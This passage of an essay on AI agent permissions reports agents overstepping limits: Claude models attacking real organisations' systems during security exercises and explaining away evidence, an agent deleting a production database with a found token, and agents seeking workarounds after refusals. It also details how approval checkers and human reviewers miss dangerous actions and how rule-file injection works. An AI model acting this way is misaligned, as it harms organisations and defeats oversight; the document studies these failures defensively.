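The first figure, from Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), comes from risk assessments at more than 150 organisations. The second is from Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used*, an account of Microsoft's 2023 report, and the third is from Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024). Microsoft was selling a product to manage such permissions. The three figures don't form a trend because the first counts identities and the others count permissions.

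The 2024 report gives the number of permissions granted as 51,000, up 22% on 2022. This is probably the number of different permissions on offer, since 51,000 grants would be tiny for the 209 million identities in the data. It is also about 22% more than the figure in the previous report, which counted over 40,000 permissions that customers could grant on the major cloud platforms. The 22% would then show how fast cloud providers add permissions, and would be little guide to how fast anyone accumulates them.

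Independent researchers have since found a smaller but still large surplus. In *Permissions on the Loose* (July 2026), Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed 789 open-source applications built from small programs that run on Amazon's cloud. They compared the permissions each application had with those its code required, and found that 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

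The average was far higher than the median because of wildcards, rules that allow every operation of a certain kind. It was about 15 for applications without wildcards and nearly 2,900 for those with them. One application had permissions for a whole image-recognition service that its code never called, because its developers had either dropped the feature or never built it.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta may have missed some permissions that an application needs, because their method can't follow calls made through certain outside software. They tested the reduced permissions in five applications, one of which failed to deploy, and found that the reduction broke one function. The same method wouldn't work for an AI agent, because its code doesn't list the steps it will take.

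Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), produced with another security company, has the largest recent dataset on employees, covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. The title is misleading, because most of the unused permissions belong to people who never opened the application in question. Among those who did, the average worker used 17% of the available permissions, which is the better figure to compare with an agent at work.

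Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), from Cyera's partner, counts a permission as one kind of action on one kind of resource. This can understate excess access. A saleswoman who may read 500 customer records and reads one of them has used that permission in full, although she could do her job with access to far fewer records. The count can also overstate the excess, because 90 days is too short to prove that a permission is unnecessary. The pump company's agent, for example, might need to return faulty goods only twice a year.

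These studies each measured permissions at a single point in time, so they show how large a surplus is but not whether it built up gradually or arrived all at once. A developer who gives a new application a wildcard permission creates the whole surplus on the first day. The agent data contain both patterns. Codex's exposure built up over 64 tasks, while Goose's was complete after one, and a single rule for Python gives Claude Code nearly everything the user's account can do. A company that watches only for many small additions would miss a single broad rule, and such rules account for most of the surplus in most of these figures.

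### Earned trust or neglect

Growing permissions might be a good sign. Users may be giving agents more authority because the agents have done well, just as employers raise an employee's spending limit after a year of sound decisions. Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust. It takes the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now let it work and step in when something goes wrong. People who gave Claude Code more freedom between August and December 2025 had grounds for it. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over that period, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session.

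Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the survey respondents, 57% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 82% if the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little harm. Both are sensible reasons, but a third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but later "stopped caring" because the requests all looked alike. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

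*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, which asked how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. More autonomy went with less review in 48 of the 77 pairings of activity and action, and it had no significant link with the use of any safeguard. These results fit less well with the view that people extend trust carefully, because developers who gave more autonomy might then be expected to add safeguards or look harder at the requests that remained. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

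Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved most kinds of action with less review than other developers did. The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and it can't establish causes. Even so, earned trust doesn't easily explain why developers would take less care where mistakes do more harm.

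The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because users can watch an agent's work closely without thinking about its permissions. The most common reason Anthropic found for an interruption was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Even users who watch for risky commands may have little time to stop one. In an Anthropic experiment, most paid testers approved a dangerous command when prompted about it directly.

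Trust can explain why someone adds a permission, but not why the permission stays after the job is done, or why a developer who trusts an agent to run one script allows every script. On the present evidence, people probably add many permissions out of trust and convenience, and many of those permissions remain because of neglect.

Surveys and averages can't settle how much each contributes, because they mostly compare different people at one moment. Researchers would need a history of each user's rules, with the date of each addition, the request that prompted it, the agent's last use of it, and any removal. The two readings predict different histories:

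| What to look at | If users extend earned trust | If users neglect permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Where permissions grow | In operations the agent has performed well | In operations that cause the most prompts |
| How wide new rules are | About as wide as the agent's past work | Much wider |
| What follows a serious mistake | Users narrow the rule that allowed it | The rules stay as they were |
| What users say when they see their own list | They recognise the rules and would grant them again | Many of the rules surprise them |

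The makers of coding agents could collect most of this, since they already count rules and sessions. Varying the software would also help. For example, they could give some users rules that expire and see which ones those users restore, though users might restore rules out of habit too.

A company with an authority register and an action log can run a small version of the test. According to the pump company's register, the agent received permission to add suppliers in September. According to the log, it first used that permission in December, for the stranger. Any trust the agent had earned by then came from ordering parts, and it had no record of choosing suppliers.

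## How authority grows while the list of permissions stays the same

Suppose the purchasing manager goes through the authority register and finds a good reason beside every entry. She might conclude that the agent's authority as a whole is reasonable. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The permissions allow nothing together that they don't allow separately.
- Each permission still has the effect it had when someone granted it.
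- The company's systems enforce the limits that people had in mind.
- Somebody has looked at all the grants together.

Any of these can be false while the register looks the same.

### Permissions that combine

Suppose the pump company had kept its September arrangement, which let the agent add suppliers. The finance director then lets the agent release payments of up to $2,000 to any supplier on the list, because the company has been losing discounts by paying late. The director assumes that every supplier on the list is real. In September, the purchasing manager had assumed that the finance department would look at a new supplier's invoice before paying it. Each permission was reasonable given what the person granting it assumed, but together they let the agent add a supplier that doesn't exist and then pay it. Segregation of duties is meant to prevent this, but the register has no entry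 for the combination of the two permissions.

A set of n permissions contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Forty permissions give 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A reviewer who considers each permission separately makes 40 judgments and examines none of the pairs. Adding a forty-first permission creates 40 new pairs, so even a careful decision about one new permission can leave 40 questions unasked.

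Most pairs are harmless, such as reading the catalogue and reading the stock list. A company can therefore list the dangerous ones and have software look for them, as Muruaga's system does. Zhou and Zhang describe other systems that search the record of an agent's actions for forbidden patterns, including ones that involve several agents. These systems catch a combination only if they observe every step. If the agent adds the false supplier through a web form that the monitor doesn't cover, the later payment looks ordinary.

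### Whether a program can check every system

Some permissions let their holder create new agents or pass permissions on, so the current list doesn't show what permissions agents could later gain. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can work this out for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. (Subjects also count as objects.) The cell P[s, o] contains the rights that subject s has over object o. Commands change the table. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights, and if they do, it carries out a fixed series of operations. An operation can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

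if "own" is in P[owner, file], enter "read" into P[friend, file].

A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't contain it. A table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Some leaks are harmless, such as when a user shares a file. To make the test useful, a user excludes the people she trusts not to pass the right on and asks whether anyone else could leak it. The pump company would probably have excluded the purchasing manager, but in September she gave the agent a permission she wasn't entitled to give.

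The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues show that a table of rights can imitate any such machine:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that represents the machine's current state.
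3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for a state and a symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

The table leaks the right that represents the machine's final state exactly when the machine reaches it. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no program can decide for every table whether a right will leak.

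Some restricted systems escape this result. If every command performs only one operation, a program can decide whether a right will leak, because a leak, if one is possible, must be possible within a limited number of commands. Harrison and colleagues put that limit at

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

for g rights, |S| subjects and |O| objects at the start. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected the proof for this case, which had wrongly assumed that removing rights could be ignored. Such systems are also unrealistic, because creating a file and recording its owner already takes two operations.

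A program can also decide the question if no command creates anything, although the calculation may take too long to be useful. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a more practical exception from the same year. In a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented, the time needed for the check grows only in proportion to the system's size. The question stays undecidable even if removals are forbidden, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

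Harrison and colleagues stress that the result doesn't prevent a company from checking its own system. Version 6 of the purchasing agent's grant allows one sub-agent at a time with a fixed set of reading permissions, so a person can work out on paper what the sub-agent could obtain. A platform where agents create other agents and write the rules for sharing permissions could be much harder to check.

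Passing such a check also wouldn't make the agent harmless. An agent that can add suppliers and release payments can pay a fake supplier without gaining any new right, so the table could still be safe in Harrison and colleagues' sense.

### An unchanged entry with a new effect

A register may list a tool that the agent can use, but the tool's provider decides what the tool does. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines updates that widen a tool's inputs while its name and the user's approval stay the same. In its test, a file-reading tool lost a restriction on where it could read and gained an input for a web address during one session. The Model Context Protocol's Python software kit sent the wider request without requiring a new approval. The source code of VS Code, a code editor, identifies a tool by its name, so an approval survives the change. Claude Code's documentation indicates that its rules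 work the same way. The documentation for Cursor and Claude Desktop was inconclusive.

Requiring a new approval after every change would close this gap but produce more approval requests. Over the updates that *SchemaCaps* studied, that rule would have produced 2,911 requests, compared with between 1,320 and 1,552 for three more selective rules. Each total includes 907 requests for new tools. The selective approach in *SchemaCaps* allows an update without a new approval if it narrows the inputs or changes only the description, so it would miss any change the provider made to the tool's behaviour at the same time.

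A company can't rely on the protocol's public registry to spot such changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that the registry keeps versions of a server's description, software package and web address, but not of its tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed 515 servers through their releases and found servers adding tools and giving existing tools new optional inputs. If the pump company's grant covers "supplier A's tools" rather than naming each one, it also covers any tools or inputs that supplier A adds later.

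Credentials can gain authority in the same way. For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets, and many developers put them in public web pages. Google's AI service, Gemini, later accepted the same keys. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that a scan of millions of websites found nearly 3,000 keys that now also worked for Gemini, where a key can give access to private files and run up charges. Willison (2026) points out that a key was harmless when the developer published it and became dangerous later, when someone enabled Gemini. A review on the day of publication would therefore have found nothing wrong.

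An agent can also inherit permissions from the application it runs in. Suppose that since 2019 the pump company's accounting program has had permission to read every invoice and release payments. That was acceptable while the program paid only the invoices that a clerk had selected. The vendor then adds an agent that decides which invoices to pay. The agent can release payments under the access list's existing entry for the accounting program, although nobody at the pump company has granted permissions to an AI agent.

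Replacing an agent's model doesn't change the agent's effective authority, but a more capable model may use parts of that authority that the old one never found. If the old purchasing agent gave up whenever a supplier's website rejected a form, the company may never have noticed that the site also accepted orders by another route. A more persistent agent may find that route on its first day.

Newer models can also be less dangerous. Anthropic put several Claude models through the same simulated hacking exercise for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems, but the gap is large enough that a company switching models needs to review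 the permissions it judged acceptable for the old one.

Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may keep a stored result after losing access to the source. If the purchasing agent reads the drawings for a new pump and notes the dimensions, it will still have those notes after its access to the drawings is removed. The register will correctly show that the agent can no longer read the drawings, but the agent can still e-mail the dimensions to a supplier. Some systems attach labels to data and carry them over to copies and summaries, so that a later check can stop the e-mail. This works only if the labels are accurate and follow the data everywhere.

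### Limits that nobody enforced

Anthropic's simulation copied a real incident. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations during security exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which the model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional company's machine. Everyone involved meant the models to attack only practice machines, but the instructions did not say which systems were part of the exercise. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the whole internet.

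Anthropic first described three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where it called them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. The September assessment is more critical of Claude Mythos 5, which had strong evidence that it was on the real internet and kept explaining it away. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in response to only about 1%.

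Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the network could reach it and its name matched the fictional target's. The model treated its ability to reach the company as evidence that the attack was allowed. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

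A written limit would have helped, though perhaps not for long. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the exercise's scope inserted. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. An agent that works for hours, as these did, will take hundreds of turns after reading its instructions. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended, but that the models should have behaved properly anyway. METR, an independent evaluator, is to investigate.

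*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. The test environment worked as designed. Bhushan contrasts this with an OpenAI case in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them. Investigators can find a broken control, but when an agent stays within controls that are too loose, the records show every control working.

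Ordinary companies have the same problem outside tests. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a customer of the hosting company Railway. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and used an access token it found in a file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Its founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, says the company did not know the token could also delete data and would never have stored it if it had known.

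Railway confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway says that narrower tokens existed but that its website didn't make clear which one to pick. According to the AI Incident Database, however, tokens of this kind could not be narrowed at all. Either way, an entry in PocketOS's register reading "token for web domains" would have stated the token's purpose correctly but understated its power. Railway recovered the data. Its website already had a 48-hour delay on deletions, and it has since extended that delay to its programming interface.

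The other case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, the set of permissions under which someone works. The interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks before acting. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the role rather than the agent. Even on Amazon's account, people expected a limit that the role's permissions did not impose. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems.

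### The sum that nobody sees

Three people in two departments made the purchasing agent's original five grants, and none of them had to look at the others' decisions. A single register solves this inside the pump company, but it doesn't help when an agent has authority from several organisations.

Suppose a software firm offers an agent that negotiates prices. The pump company tells it the most it would pay for a motor, and supplier A tells it the least it would accept. Both disclosures are sensible because a negotiator needs to know its client's limit. But if the same agent serves both companies, it knows both limits and can decide who gets the better deal. Each company's register records only its own disclosure, so someone would have to know about both relationships to object. Bucci and colleagues accept that an agent may combine authority it has received with permissions it holds independently,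 so forbidding all such combinations would go too far.

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could go through a related process, which they call gradual disempowerment. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and taxes. As AI systems come to do a job better or more cheaply, each company or ministry has a good reason to hand that job over, and those that refuse may fall behind. People also lose influence over culture as AI systems produce more of what they read and watch. Losses in one area weaken people's influence in the others. For example, a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and by the time people want to reverse it, they may no longer be able to.

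As with the purchasing agent, every step can look reasonable to whoever takes it. But the pump company can end a grant, while a society that has come to depend on AI systems may have no single grant to end and no single principal who could end it.

In a set of rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that if human work loses its value, people will still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. Most people could still lose their influence while a few owners and political leaders gain a great deal. That is a serious danger, but a different one from everyone losing control. Those few could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to coordinate. Davidson therefore thinks that the convincing versions of the argument either end with a small group of humans in power or depend on misaligned AI, meaning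 systems that don't reliably pursue what people want. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because they are often selfish or incompetent.

A well-aligned AI system could faithfully pursue a ministry's goals while the minister signs whatever it proposes. The minister would then have formal authority but no real authority. The leaders Davidson describes are safe only if their advisers serve them personally rather than their institutions, and that would bring the concentration of power he warns about.

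Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a trend can reverse or split into several. Davidson similarly expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response. Jedlička is not entirely reassured, because he expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious conflict of its own.

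The company cases give some support to this view, since Railway and Amazon both changed their systems quickly, but they did so after something had visibly gone wrong. A slow transfer of influence might produce no such event, in which case people would have to measure it to notice it. Few measurements exist. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. That is a fast shift from advice to action, but the count doesn't distinguish actions that people requested from those an agent chose by itself, and people may have requested all of them.

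## Whether reviews and approvals catch excess permissions

The pump company could have caught its September mistake in three ways. The agent's software could have required someone's approval before the agent added the stranger as a supplier. Someone could have reviewed the agent's permissions in November and noticed that it no longer needed the one for adding suppliers. Or an auditor could have traced that permission back to the purchasing manager and found that she had no right to give it.

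An approval, an access review and an audit look at different things, so each misses some of what the others can find:

| Check | What someone looks at | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One proposed action | A harmful action, before it happens | A permission the agent hasn't tried to use |
| Access review | The permissions an agent holds | A permission that nobody needs any more | Misuse of a permission the agent does need |
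| Audit | Records of past actions and grants | An action without a valid grant, or a grant from someone who wasn't entitled to make it | An action that nobody recorded |

Approvals do little about excess permissions, because the agent usually keeps them whether its request is approved or refused. If a manager refuses to register an unfamiliar supplier, the agent can still propose another the next day. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal.

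An approval can also fail because the prompt omits information the approver needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. "E-mail these dimensions to supplier A" looks harmless to a manager who doesn't know that the agent copied them from a confidential drawing.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

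In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated checker that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code. The people caught 13.6% of the commands and the checker caught 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

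| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the checker and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Six cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a person adds little protection against commands the checker misses.

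People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate didn't change.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts concern harmless commands and even a perfectly careful person would approve nearly all of them. The experiment is more informative because the right answer is known.

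The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a job. They may have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, such as disliking the proposed design, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. But they are evidently reading the plans, so a plan is a better place to ask about permissions than a single command.

The experiment has limits. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have read less carefully than developers protecting their own work. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, and subtler ones would probably have got past more people. Anthropic also had a product change to justify.

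Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Users had chosen their own settings and a language model graded the harm, so some of the difference may have other causes.

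### What the automated checker misses

Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checker as a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. As a result, neither the agent's arguments nor text on a hostile web page can easily lead it to approve an action. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious for a second pass to reason about.

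| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. The overreaching actions tested were 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true share let through could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The data leaks tested were 1,000 synthetic attempts.

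Anthropic has since strengthened the checker. In a pilot with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, the checker's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed those attacks to get past the checker, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous actions it misses in ordinary work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent tried to overwrite the code's stored history, and the checker treated the request as permission. The purchasing manager's click on the $620 motor is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the checker's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

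Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, despite the detection rate of 13.6%. The testers were clicking through a long series of prompts, and the advice makes sense only if people get few enough requests to examine each one properly.

### Asking fewer questions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred. The second can produce the worse result, even though most people assume it is safer. Each routine request uses up some of the attention the person will need for a dangerous one.

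Anthropic's detection rates give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If a guard sends every dangerous command to someone who has already answered 50 prompts, that person stops about 5% of them. If another guard sends only half of the dangerous commands, but to someone fresh, that person stops

0.5 × 17% = 8.5%.

The second guard does better despite missing half the danger. (Both results are poor, which is a reason to limit what the agent can do as well.)

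Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A message in the purchasing mailbox could lead the agent to make thirty trivial requests before the one the attacker wants approved.

Standing rules, which can reduce the number of questions users have to answer, did worse than expected in an experiment with people who weren't software developers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. For another, a model reviewed the actions. The third group first set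 a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent acted. When asked, they mostly said yes, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. The other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

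Each person in this group faced seven overreaching actions, so together they stopped about 40% of them. Those asked to approve every action stopped about 60%. Both groups caught a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Yan asked people about at most 18 actions, described them in plain language, and made more than a third of them overreaching. People may do reasonably well when they are asked few questions and those questions often matter.

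The wording of an approval prompt also matters. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports of file problems involved uninformative prompts, such as a request to run "python3 setup.py". Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For the purchasing agent, "this order can be cancelled until 5 p.m." would be more useful than the name of a tool.

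### Reviewing permissions every quarter

Suppose a company has 300 agents with 40 permissions each. Reviewing every permission once a quarter requires 12,000 decisions each time. At 30 seconds per decision, that takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. Thirty seconds is long enough to read the name of a permission, but probably not to find out who asked for it and whether the job it was for still exists. Checking each agent's 780 pairs of permissions for dangerous combinations by hand would add another 234,000 decisions.

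Companies have long reviewed their employees' permissions in this way, often because regulators require it. Groll (2025) had data from one quarterly review at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the permission | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove it | 887 | 1.2% |
| None | 3,461 | 4.8% |

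That is about one removal per reviewer, so many reviewers probably approved everything they looked at.

Whether the reviewers removed too few permissions depends on how many were excessive. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts to estimate the share of excessive permissions in medium-sized and large organisations, and their answers averaged 22.8%. If the share was the same in this organisation, the reviewers removed only about one excess permission in twenty. But the experts were guessing about organisations in general, and Groll expected most of the permissions in this organisation to be correct.

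Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, recommends tracking the share of permissions that each review removes, and warns that a very low share may mean either excellent controls or tired reviewers. A company could find out which by borrowing Anthropic's method, adding some permissions it knows are unnecessary to the review list, without making them usable, and counting how many the reviewers remove.

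In a laboratory study, Baumer and colleagues gave 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security, a page describing the jobs in an invented marketing department. Each participant then reviewed 160 permissions, taking 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds a decision. Excessive permissions made up 50% of the total before the reviews and 21.6% of those that remained afterward. One person accepted all 160 and another rejected them all.

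These participants removed far more than reviewers do in companies, partly because there was more to remove, but also because they had all the information on one page and no colleague would complain. In a company, a reviewer who removes a needed permission takes the blame alone, while everyone who approved an unnecessary one shares the responsibility. Even when the permission belongs to an agent, the mechanics who rely on the agent might object to its removal.

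Researchers have tried several ways to improve reviews, with mixed results. Baumer and colleagues preset the answer to "reject" for a third of their participants, who removed 77 permissions on average, compared with 67.5 for those who started without a preset answer. But the "reject" group also removed more permissions that people needed, and the overall quality of the reviews didn't change significantly. Presetting "accept" shortened reviews by 24%, and presetting "reject" shortened them by 16%.

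Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, redesigned the access review interface to show reviewers more about users, their jobs and their access history. They compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 people. The redesign made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. A better interface seems mainly to make reviews faster.

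Requiring a written note with each decision doesn't guarantee careful review either. One expert told Baumer and colleagues about a company with this rule, where a reviewer typed question marks in every box. The experts were more hopeful about grouping decisions, so that a reviewer can use one click to remove all the permissions of someone who has left. In the experiment, the six fastest participants, who took six minutes or less, were much less accurate than the rest, and participants' ratings of their own performance correlated fairly well with their accuracy. A company could therefore ask reviewers how well they think they did, and have a second person check the work of anyone who finished suspiciously fast.

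Schira suggests reviewing permissions whenever the holder's job changes, and otherwise checking risky ones every quarter and read-only ones once a year. If ten of each agent's 40 permissions are risky and the rest are read-only, the scheduled checks for the 300 agents would require 21,000 decisions a year, compared with 48,000 if every permission were checked quarterly. But a read-only permission can still be dangerous in combination with another.

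A company that trains an automated approver on its managers' past decisions should expect it to inherit their bias toward approval. Groll describes an attempt to find careless decisions by modeling each reviewer and letting the other reviewers' models vote on every decision. In the first version, the models nearly always voted to keep the permission, largely because reviewers had nearly always done so. The researchers then gave more weight to models of reviewers who had made similar decisions.

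### Comparing permissions with use

Software can narrow down what people have to review by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it uses. Let H be the set of permissions it holds and U(t) the set it has used in the last t days. The candidates for removal are

H \ U(t),

the permissions in H that are not in U(t). This takes almost no human attention, because the company already has both lists if it keeps good logs.

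An attack can make an unnecessary permission look necessary in this comparison by getting the agent to use it. On 1 December, the comparison would have caught the purchasing agent's unused permission to add suppliers, but a month later it would have missed that permission because the agent had used it to register the stranger.

The method also fails on permissions that an agent rarely needs. Groll mentions an office worker who must submit a balance sheet once a year. With a 90-day window, that permission looks unused about three quarters of the time. A 13-month window would keep it, but would also keep every permission that the agent last needed a year ago.

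No window of usage data is long enough to show whether an emergency permission is still needed. The purchasing agent might go five years without having to stop an order for faulty seals, and the company would still want it to be able to. A reviewer can't tell such a permission from a forgotten one by looking at the log, because the log shows no use of either. Somebody has to write down what the permission is for, and the reviewer has to read it.

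### Removing a permission to see whether the task still succeeds

A more direct test is to remove a permission and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. These agents read rule files that describe how a project works, and an attacker who can edit one can slip in their own instructions.

In the running example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells it to upload an archive to an outside computer first. Aletheia works as follows:

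1. A language model translates the rule file into a list of permissions. The upload needs three: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the outside computer.
2. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with all the permissions that the file requests. It then tests whether the renamed function works.
3. It restores the project, removes one permission and runs the task again. The agent still sees the instruction to upload the archive but can't carry it out.
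4. It repeats this for each of the other permissions, always starting from the full list.

Let A(C) be everything that the full configuration C allows, and A(C⁻ᵖ) what remains without permission p. Aletheia calls p unnecessary if the function works after both runs and

A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C),

which means that removing p really did take something away. Without this condition the test could mislead. If another permission covers the whole folder, for example, the agent can still read the archive after losing the specific permission for it, and its success proves nothing.

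Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. These results come from only one small task and one model, GPT-5.5. A harmless file can be flagged because a permission that is useless for renaming a function may be essential for publishing the program.

A company can't always remove all the permissions that Aletheia finds unnecessary. An agent with two editing programs, for example, can lose either one but not both. To find a set that it can safely remove, the company would have to remove permissions cumulatively and test the agent after each step. A failed run doesn't prove that a removed permission is necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

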